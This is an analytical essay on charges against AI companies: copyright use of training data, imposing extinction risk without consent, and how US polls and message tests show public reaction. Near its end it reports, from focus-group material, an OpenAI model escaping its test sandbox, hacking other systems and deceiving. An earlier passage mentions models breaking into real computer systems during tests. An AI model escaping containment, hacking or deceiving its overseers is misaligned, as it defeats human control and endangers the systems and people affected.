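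The reply is right about what copyright protects. Nobody owns a style, a plot device or a fact, and if creators could charge for these, writers would owe money to everyone they had read. It is less convincing about how the companies behaved. A student has to buy the book or borrow it from a library that did, while Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books. Scale also matters. Societies may let people learn freely from books partly because each reader can write only a few of their own. That would be a good reason for legislators to write a new rule for machines, but it doesn't show that the companies broke existing law.

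Some creators don't want a stricter rule. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling as a disservice to fair use, which writers also rely on when they quote others' work.

### Who can afford a licence?

Another reply is that compulsory licensing would protect the richest AI companies from competition. The best example is Ross, which closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, years before any court had decided whether it had done wrong. By contrast, the settlement Anthropic agreed to in September 2025 came to less than 1 percent of the company's value, which investors had just put at $183 billion.

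This objection is weaker for frontier models than for smaller ones. Training a frontier model already costs far more than a startup can raise, so licence fees would exclude few more competitors. According to the UK government report, British startups mostly adapt models that others have built. The cost of permission could decide whether their projects, and those of university researchers, go ahead.

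Large owners have an advantage as well. A record label can negotiate with OpenAI, but an illustrator cannot, and a developer that needs billions of items will not contact each maker. Collective licences would help, because one body could bargain for thousands of people. In December 2025, India's government went further and proposed a compulsory blanket licence. Any developer could train on work it had obtained lawfully, in return for fees that collecting societies would pass on to the owners. The scheme would give small companies access to training material and pay small creators, but creators could not refuse to have their work used.

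### When the accused becomes a customer

India's proposal separates two complaints that the word "theft" combines: that the companies did not pay and that they did not ask. A licence agreement addresses both, and it can quickly turn opponents into partners. The major record labels sued the AI music services Suno and Udio in June 2024 for copying songs on a massive scale. By the end of November 2025, Universal had settled with Udio, Warner had settled with both services, and the companies that settled were planning licensed services together.

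An AI company can therefore be decent by the creators' own standards, so their charge is about conduct. Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained, an organization that certifies models whose makers obtained consent, whereas McKibben could not offer an oil company a similar certificate.

Every licence also strengthens the case against companies that refuse to buy one. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) reports that the American campaign cites existing deals as proof that a market works. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, makes the same point in a brief against OpenAI in the New York case. If developers can buy training rights, taking the work for free costs its owner a sale, which counts against fair use. *The New York Times* has licensed its articles to Amazon, which helps its lawsuit against OpenAI.

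Under Alsup's ruling, companies have a cheaper alternative to a licence. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, many of them secondhand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that this was lawful, but that buying a copy did not excuse having pirated the same book earlier. If other courts agree, a developer that buys its books from the start can train on each one for the price of a used paperback, without the author's consent and without paying her.

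Some creators would refuse to license their work at any price because they fear being replaced. The public partly shares this feeling. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 Americans, 71 percent called it unacceptable for filmmakers to replace all actors with AI characters, and 50 percent objected to AI writing the script. But a studio could do both with a model whose makers had licensed every film in its training data. The complaint would then be about lost work, which the charge of theft does not cover.

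The charge of theft also does little to restrain frontier AI. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the pirated files, but the company kept its models. A company that paid every author in full could still build superintelligence, and its licences would not address objections about physical danger.

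## Imposing risk without consent: the charge against frontier AI companies

Campaigners accuse frontier AI companies of putting everyone on Earth in danger without asking them. This charge concerns people who have never opened a chatbot as much as those who use one every day, and it rests on four premises:

1. Leading developers say their products might kill or disempower everyone.
2. They build those products anyway.
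3. The people in danger have not agreed to it.
4. Imposing such a risk on people without their agreement is wrong.

If all four are true, the companies are already doing wrong, whether or not a catastrophe ever happens. Drunk driving is likewise illegal even when the driver hits no one, because it risks other people's lives. The companies' accusers therefore don't have to prove that a product injured somebody, which is the hardest part of the cases against oil companies and chatbot makers.

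### A statement and a resignation

On October 22, 2025, a group that included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which they signed, calls for the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026.

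The signatories want both conditions met, so they would keep a provably safe superintelligence banned if the public did not want it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained most directly about the lack of permission. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he said in the press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, more mildly described the proposal as requiring adequate safety measures. The statement does not specify how to measure public buy-in, and a poll, a referendum and a treaty would each give a say to different people.

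In February 2026, Russell said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this a "total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026).

The most widely read version of this charge came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced on September 8, 2026, that he was quitting. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who had left Anthropic earlier in the year, gave a less specific warning that the world was in peril from a whole series of crises, Gizmodo reported.

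In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made him a credible witness, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise on safety. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His testimony therefore supports a claim about the companies' incentives better than a claim that Anthropic had already been careless.

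Politicians immediately made the same charge. Senator Bernie Sanders said the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity" and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon, from the other end of American politics, said the industry's "oligarchs" had "put the nation and mankind in jeopardy" (quoted in Curi, 2026, *Scoop*).

### What developers admit

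Sanders was right about the admissions. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly to Coxon and agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and he wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He instead feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors.

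His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Chief executives have said similar things for years. In a 2015 blog post Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the interviewer Logan Bartlett in 2023 that he saw a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. His estimate included misuse of AI by people and conflict between nations, and such a catastrophe need not mean extinction, though journalists often report the figure as the chance that AI destroys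 humanity. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, which warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also conceded that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. On their own, these warnings would be weak evidence of what the company believes, because firms list even remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played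 the danger down.

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. Investors can read them and decide not to buy, but everyone else shares the danger without getting a prospectus or a chance to decline. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, used this contrast to argue that AI needs a second prospectus. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. A driver who hits a pedestrian can usually compensate her through his insurer, but an AI company could not compensate people for the harm Anthropic describes.

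The companies are almost certainly pressing on. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Both companies had taken steps to pause some work that summer, after their models broke into real computer systems during tests. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the development Hubinger fears most.

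None of this shows that the danger is real, and the assessments cited here are personal judgments about something that has never happened. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent.

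A charge of recklessness can hold despite this uncertainty. A man who points a gun at a crowd and pulls the trigger, believing there is a one-in-ten chance it is loaded, has done wrong even if the gun turns out to be empty. But a government that wants to shut down part of an industry needs better grounds than the fears of the industry's founders.

The argument also applies best to the companies that talk most openly about the risk. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, dismissed fears of extinction for years. A company that sincerely shares his view may be mistaken, or negligent if it never investigated the risk, but it is not knowingly risking anyone's life. An AI company could therefore weaken the case against it by keeping quiet, which would leave the public worse informed.

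Some critics claim more than the admissions support. The writer Cal Newport titled his response to Hubinger *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. But people make threats to get something, and Hubinger was admitting to a danger he wants to prevent. Unlike the chairman in Knobe's experiment, who said he did not care about the harm, the executives say they care a great deal, though they still go ahead.

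### Chosen and imposed risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more danger people accept when they choose it. Writing in *Science*, he compared deaths per hour of exposure from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, with deaths from things people can hardly avoid, such as the electricity supply. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. By that very rough ratio, someone who would volunteer for a 1 in 10 chance of death in return for AI's possible benefits would tolerate an imposed chance of only 1 in 10,000.

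Starr inferred what people accept from what they put up with, but a family living beside a power plant may be unable to afford to move. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people directly. In a 1987 review in *Science*, Slovic reported that whether people had chosen a risk was only one of several things that mattered to them. They also wanted more protection from dangers they could not control, that might kill many at once, that fell unfairly on some people, or that were new and poorly understood. Superintelligence has all of these features, so the lack of consent may not be what troubles people most about it.

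Slovic also found that the public considered nuclear power far more dangerous than experts did, which allowed the nuclear industry to treat public fear as ignorance. AI companies can't easily do the same, because their own senior researchers also fear the technology.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asked when people may expose others to risk, which is a separate question from what risks people tolerate. He started from the principle that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Without exceptions, this principle would make ordinary life impossible, since even cooking can start a fire next door. Hansson therefore holds that others may override the right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

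Driving roughly passes Hansson's test, because drivers endanger one another, nearly everyone benefits from the roads, and the same traffic laws apply to every driver. Frontier AI fits the test badly, because a few thousand people at a handful of companies create the danger and stand to become rich, while a farmer in Bangladesh shares the danger but owns no stock. The companies can answer that the farmer would gain from new medicines and cheaper goods. To pass the test with that answer, they would have to show that he will actually receive those gains and that they are worth the risk to him.

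### One in a million, times eight billion

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines riding in a taxi with two family members. A drawbridge starts to rise, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver, unlike AI developers, at least asked. Like them, he would also be risking his own life, but that does not give him the right to risk anyone else's.

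Häggström then supposes that a new AI model has only a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

For each person, this risk is smaller than the average American's chance of dying in an accident on an ordinary day. Yet the expected number of deaths is 8,000, and few people would let a company release a product that was certain to kill that many strangers. With Hubinger's figure of 10 percent, the expected number is 800 million, more than the roughly 600 million people who die of all causes in a decade.

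The calculation treats 8,000 certain deaths as equal to a tiny chance that everyone dies. The world would mourn 8,000 deaths and carry on, whereas extinction would also prevent all future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10 quadrillion people could yet live on Earth. Counting them raises the expected loss from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. Häggström distrusts such results because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers can make almost any action look forbidden. He also thinks it unnecessary to invoke the far future when the people alive today are at risk.

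The calculation also covers only one release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI in return for its possible benefits. If a company applied that limit to each new model separately, and each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

The expected number of deaths would be the same if all 8 billion people had volunteered. That number measures the size of the gamble, but whether the gamble wrongs anyone depends on whether people had a right to be asked.

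### Would a right to refuse forbid driving?

Drivers put pedestrians at risk without getting their consent. If one refusal could stop any activity that puts others at risk, nobody could drive, fly a plane over a town or run a vaccination program. Häggström accepts this objection to requiring everyone's consent. He cites Hansson, who argued that giving each person a veto would prohibit any project that affects many people, and that anything less should not be called informed consent.

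Premise 4 is therefore too broad. A more defensible version is that it is wrong to impose a grave and irreversible risk on people unless they share fairly in the benefits and a legitimate public decision has approved the risk. Driving and vaccination both meet this standard. Legislatures license drivers and require insurance. Regulators approve a vaccine after trials have measured its risks, and most recipients, or their parents, have agreed to it. Neither a bad driver nor a faulty vaccine can kill everyone, so society can learn from the mistake.

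Under the revised premise, the companies would need a public decision, which is a less demanding requirement than consent from each of 8 billion people. This requirement is close to what the signatories of the superintelligence statement mean by "buy-in".

### Can governments agree for their citizens?

Elected governments routinely accept risks on behalf of their citizens, such as when they license nuclear power plants. AI companies operate openly and legally, and the Trump administration, which Americans elected, wants them to win the race with China. The companies can reasonably say they have as much permission as most industries get.

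Häggström replies that real democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters were well informed about it. Hardly any policy has met that standard. A fairer standard would require a legislature to hear about the danger and then decide. The European Union has come closer to this than the United States, since its AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models while letting them continue their work. Congress has heard the warnings but has not decided either way, and its inaction is a weak form of permission.

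An elected government can also gamble without telling the public. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a report dated the following year, they found this very unlikely but called further work on the question "highly desirable". Almost no American voters knew that the project existed.

Even a clear vote in Congress could give consent only for Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the people at risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law requires states to regulate AI because of this danger. If so, the United States could not accept the risk on behalf of the rest of the world, just as one country may not consent to the pollution of its neighbor's river.

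### Could the benefits justify the danger?

About 60 million people die every year. If building superintelligence a year earlier prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 6 million lives. That is far more than the 8,000 expected deaths from a one in a million chance of killing everyone, but far fewer than the 800 million from a 10 percent chance. On these made-up numbers, the gamble breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 1,300. Someone who expects superintelligence to prevent more deaths would accept a higher risk, so a good part of the dispute is about the size of the benefit and the risk, and nobody knows either.

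A good chance of benefit does not replace consent, however. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure the operation will help. The superintelligence statement also begins by saying that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, and its supporters hope to get these from systems built for particular problems. If they are right, only the benefits that such systems can't provide could justify building superintelligence.

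Defenders of the companies have a strong answer, which is that no policy has everyone's consent. A person with a fatal disease might gladly accept a 10 percent risk for a chance at a cure, and critics who want a ban would be imposing it on her without her agreement. But a later government can lift a ban, though too late for her, while nobody can undo an extinction. That is a good reason to wait if the risk is as high as Hubinger thinks, but a much weaker one if it is one in a million.

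### If someone else would build it anyway

In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders say the company exists largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The reasoning is that powerful AI is coming regardless, so careful people should be among those who build it. Marks cited commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as reasons companies continue.

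A careful company can lower the risk of catastrophe by entering the race. Suppose reckless companies alone would create a 20 percent risk, and a careful rival that took the lead would cut it to 15 percent. Everyone would be safer, including people who never gave permission. But if the careful company's entry made the others hurry and cut corners, the risk might rise to 25 percent instead, and nobody can observe what would have happened had it stayed out.

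The industry's history gives some reason for suspicion. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for humanity's benefit, OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and then xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Each founder could claim to be the careful one, and together they created the race that each now cites as a reason to continue. Coxon described "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that helps people justify pushing ahead.

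Executives also say they cannot stop alone. According to Market Realist, Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to "disarm" but that investors would fire them for doing so unilaterally. This excuse is weaker for Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that a special class of shares lets its founders largely control the company indefinitely, so its new shareholders could not easily remove Amodei for slowing down. Rivals could still overtake the company if it slowed down, however.

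A law binding every company would remove much of the problem. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Pachocki wrote in September that he favored binding rules. People who build a dangerous technology only because others will have good reason to want such rules, and they are much harder to call reckless if they work to get them passed.

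### Tobacco, oil and an open secret

Campaigners needed leaked or subpoenaed documents to show that cigarette makers and Exxon had known about the harm. AI executives discuss the danger publicly in interviews, blog posts and prospectuses, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding it. Bannon claimed that they had "lied from the beginning" about it, but Altman published his fears in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI.

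The same openness strengthens the charge of recklessness. The Sentencing Council's definition depends on whether someone foresaw a risk and took it anyway. Prosecutors usually have to infer this from circumstances, but AI executives have volunteered that they are taking a risk they foresee, and some have estimated its probability as a percentage.

Disclosing the risk also excuses an AI company less than it excused a tobacco company. A warning on a cigarette pack moves some of the responsibility to the smoker, who can choose not to smoke, but the public can't opt out of the risk from superintelligence. Oil is a closer comparison, because climate change harms even people who burn little fuel. But drivers share more of the blame for emissions than most people do for superintelligence. A student who uses ChatGPT for an essay adds slightly to OpenAI's revenue but has no say in which model it trains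 next.

Some critics still prefer to accuse AI companies of deceit. In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Guest (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies and argues that they knowingly mislead the public to sell products. The charges of deceit and of imposing risk could both be true, since a company might exaggerate what its chatbot can do today and still sincerely fear what it will build later. But a campaigner who tells people never to believe AI executives cannot also rely on the executives' word that the danger is real, and would need independent evidence.

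### Warning in public, opposing the rules

In August 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen accused AI companies of "staggering and disgusting" hypocrisy for warning about AI cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

OpenAI's record gives this some support. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, saying such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

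A company can fear a technology and still think a particular bill is badly written, so opposing one bill proves little. Altman's reversal on licensing is more damaging because he opposed the kind of rule he had proposed.

The charge fits Anthropic less well. It asked for changes to SB 1047, then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, the weaker California law that followed. But as Mowshowitz reads its position, Anthropic will slow its AI development only if the whole industry does.

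The companies' hypocrisy matters because it undermines their best excuse, that competition forces them to take risks with other people's lives. An executive who makes this excuse should welcome a rule that also binds his competitors. If he opposes that rule, he can no longer blame competition alone. But hypocrisy does not make a warning false or show that any particular law would work.

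## Does the charge of imposed risk persuade? Polls and message tests

When pollsters ask about AI, most Americans say it could threaten humanity. Few rank it among the country's biggest problems, and there is little evidence about how many have voted, donated, protested or written to a politician because of it. These are three separate measures, of agreement, salience and action respectively.

People can also believe AI is dangerous without accepting the charge of imposed risk. Someone may think AI could kill everyone and still blame China for the race, or consider the gamble worthwhile. The best-known polls measure belief in the danger, which is one premise of the charge, but not agreement with its conclusion that the companies are doing wrong.

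### Four polls and four questions

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 17 percent called that outcome "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, so 37 percent saw more than a moderate risk.

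The survey began five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that his warning drew 142 million views on X alone, so the poll may have measured opinion at a peak.

Other polls have produced very different totals. In 2023 YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll by the magazine The Argument on whether voters thought extinction was likely. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two publications, a university and a commercial pollster ran these four polls, so none came from a campaign group.

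| Source | Date | Who answered | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 3, 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Jain | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
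| Quinnipiac University | Published September 30, 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The totals conflict less than they seem to. A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. Her concern is enough for the charge of imposed risk, which does not require the catastrophe to be likely.

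Questions about concern tend to produce high numbers, though. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought YouGov's wording probably biased its results. One likely reason is that the question suggests extinction to people who may never have considered it, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. In another survey, reported in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That question didn't mention AI, so some of the worry about AI may be a general unease about technology.

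People also worry about different dangers from AI. When Quinnipiac University asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Campaigners against superintelligence mostly warn about a loss of control, which is the less common fear.

Repeating the same question is a better way to see whether opinion has changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Politico's poll found a smaller political gap, with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. Clearer Thinking, a group that makes tools for better reasoning, asked Americans about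 16 AI worries in October 2025 and found no significant effect of politics on overall concern. Liberals and conservatives may be moving apart, but so far this is because liberals have become more worried while conservatives' concern has stayed about the same.

### Slower, paused or stopped

About as many Americans want restraint on AI as express concern about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

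The Pew Research Center found in August 2026 that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the main fear in Pew's survey was about jobs, so the result has little to do with the findings on extinction that it is often quoted beside.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the options a poll offers. Politico's respondents could say that AI was "good enough" and developers should pause, or that development should continue because of its benefits. Forty-eight percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people who would accept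 a pause seem to prefer a milder option when one is available. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the superintelligence statement, paid for its own survey. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the firm's survey of 2,000 adults, conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The institute's headline finding was that a combined 64 percent thought developers should either not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never build it. A campaign group has an interest in a large number, but the independent polls on the pace of AI development point in the same direction.

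Respondents lose nothing by giving any of these answers. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Slower development hurts the companies, but respondents may not expect it to affect them. The question did not mention effects such as a delayed medicine or a smaller pension fund, and support might fall if it did.

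### Far down the list

In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. Two percent put AI first and another 2 percent put it second, while 45 percent put the cost of living first or second.

The September warnings did not obviously change this. In late October, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). On election day, about four in ten voters said the economy was the most important issue, and about three in ten said the state of democracy was (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

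The Argument's poll is especially useful because it asked the same people about both the danger of AI and their top issues. Of the voters surveyed, 27 percent thought extinction because of AI was likely, and 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25 percent thought extinction was likely but did not list AI. That leaves about 2 percent who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction was likely.

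The other 4 percent of voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely. They make up about one in eighteen of the 73 percent who were not believers. Rounding makes these fractions rough, but the two rates are close. Voters who expected AI to end humanity were apparently only slightly more likely, if at all, to call it a priority. That is discouraging for a campaign that hopes to make AI a higher priority for voters by convincing them of the danger.

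The Argument's staff think the danger seems theoretical to people as long as it does not touch their own lives. Jain compared it with abortion, where polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. On this view, salience could rise very quickly after a disaster, which campaigners cannot plan for and should not want.

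The commenter on the forum post saw a similar pattern with climate change. More than half of young people in one survey agreed that humanity was doomed, yet support for Europe's green parties did not surge. Concern about AI is already higher when the issue affects people's own communities. In a poll that EconoTimes cites, 72 percent opposed an AI data center in their community, though a person can oppose a data center without having any view on superintelligence.

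### Eighteen messages about AI

Polls show what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them. A message test compares how people respond to different wordings or themes. The best-known one on AI risk suggests that the charge of imposed risk does not persuade well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find which would make them most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

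There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages each time. Altogether they answered nearly 16,000 questions, and each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it highest, at fourth.

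Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no reason to belittle the idea. But they expected extinction messages to fail, and they present the test as confirmation. They give three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with something unconnected to their own experience.

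### How a message can come last and still be believed

The method, which researchers call maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose. A simple way to score it is to subtract the number of times people chose a message as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose ten people see the same four messages once:

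| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

The scores add up to zero because every question produces one winner and one loser. They rank the messages by preference but don't measure how much people believe them. Extinction could get the same −0.4 whether all ten people believed all four messages and would sign a petition about any of them, or all ten thought every message was nonsense.

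A survey question that allows only one answer can understate how much people worry about the risks they don't pick. When one American survey asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, about 4 percent picked AI and 42 percent picked nuclear war. Someone who thought AI had a one in ten chance of ending humanity, and nuclear war a one in nine chance, would have picked nuclear war.

For the same reason, the test by Trippenbach and colleagues does not show whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act than they would have been without any message. Showing that would require a comparison group that read nothing. The ranking is still useful to a campaigner who can afford only one advertisement, since she also has to choose between messages.

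Three messages are also too few to judge a theme reliably. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did badly enough to lower the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. A different writer might have produced better extinction messages, but the extinction theme did poorly in nearly every group, which suggests that wording was not the whole problem.

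Messages about jobs did well in the test, but people in focus groups rarely connected the threat to their work with politics, even though they cared deeply about that work. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also recorded only which messages people said would move them to act, not whether they did. The paper's closest measure of behavior is its data on internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite years of publicity, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

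Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. These messages are also about catastrophe, but the danger is familiar and a weapon usually has a person behind it. The result fits Quinnipiac's finding that more people fear what humans will do with AI than what AI will do by itself. Warnings of catastrophe may be more persuasive when they include a human villain. Accusing a company of imposing risk provides one, but warning only that AI could kill everyone leaves the company out.

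Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and, by their account, affected both opinion and policy. They reply that the audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many older viewers remembered bombed cities. If they are right, AI extinction was hard to believe in October 2025 partly because nothing like it had ever happened, and a real incident might make it easier to believe.

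### Executives' warnings and a real hack

An incident occurred the following summer. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm held on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to arguments for AI safety rules and recorded their reactions on a dial.

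The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an incident involving Hugging Face. In Engagious's summary, an OpenAI model escaped from its "sandbox" (a closed testing environment), hacked others and engaged in deception.

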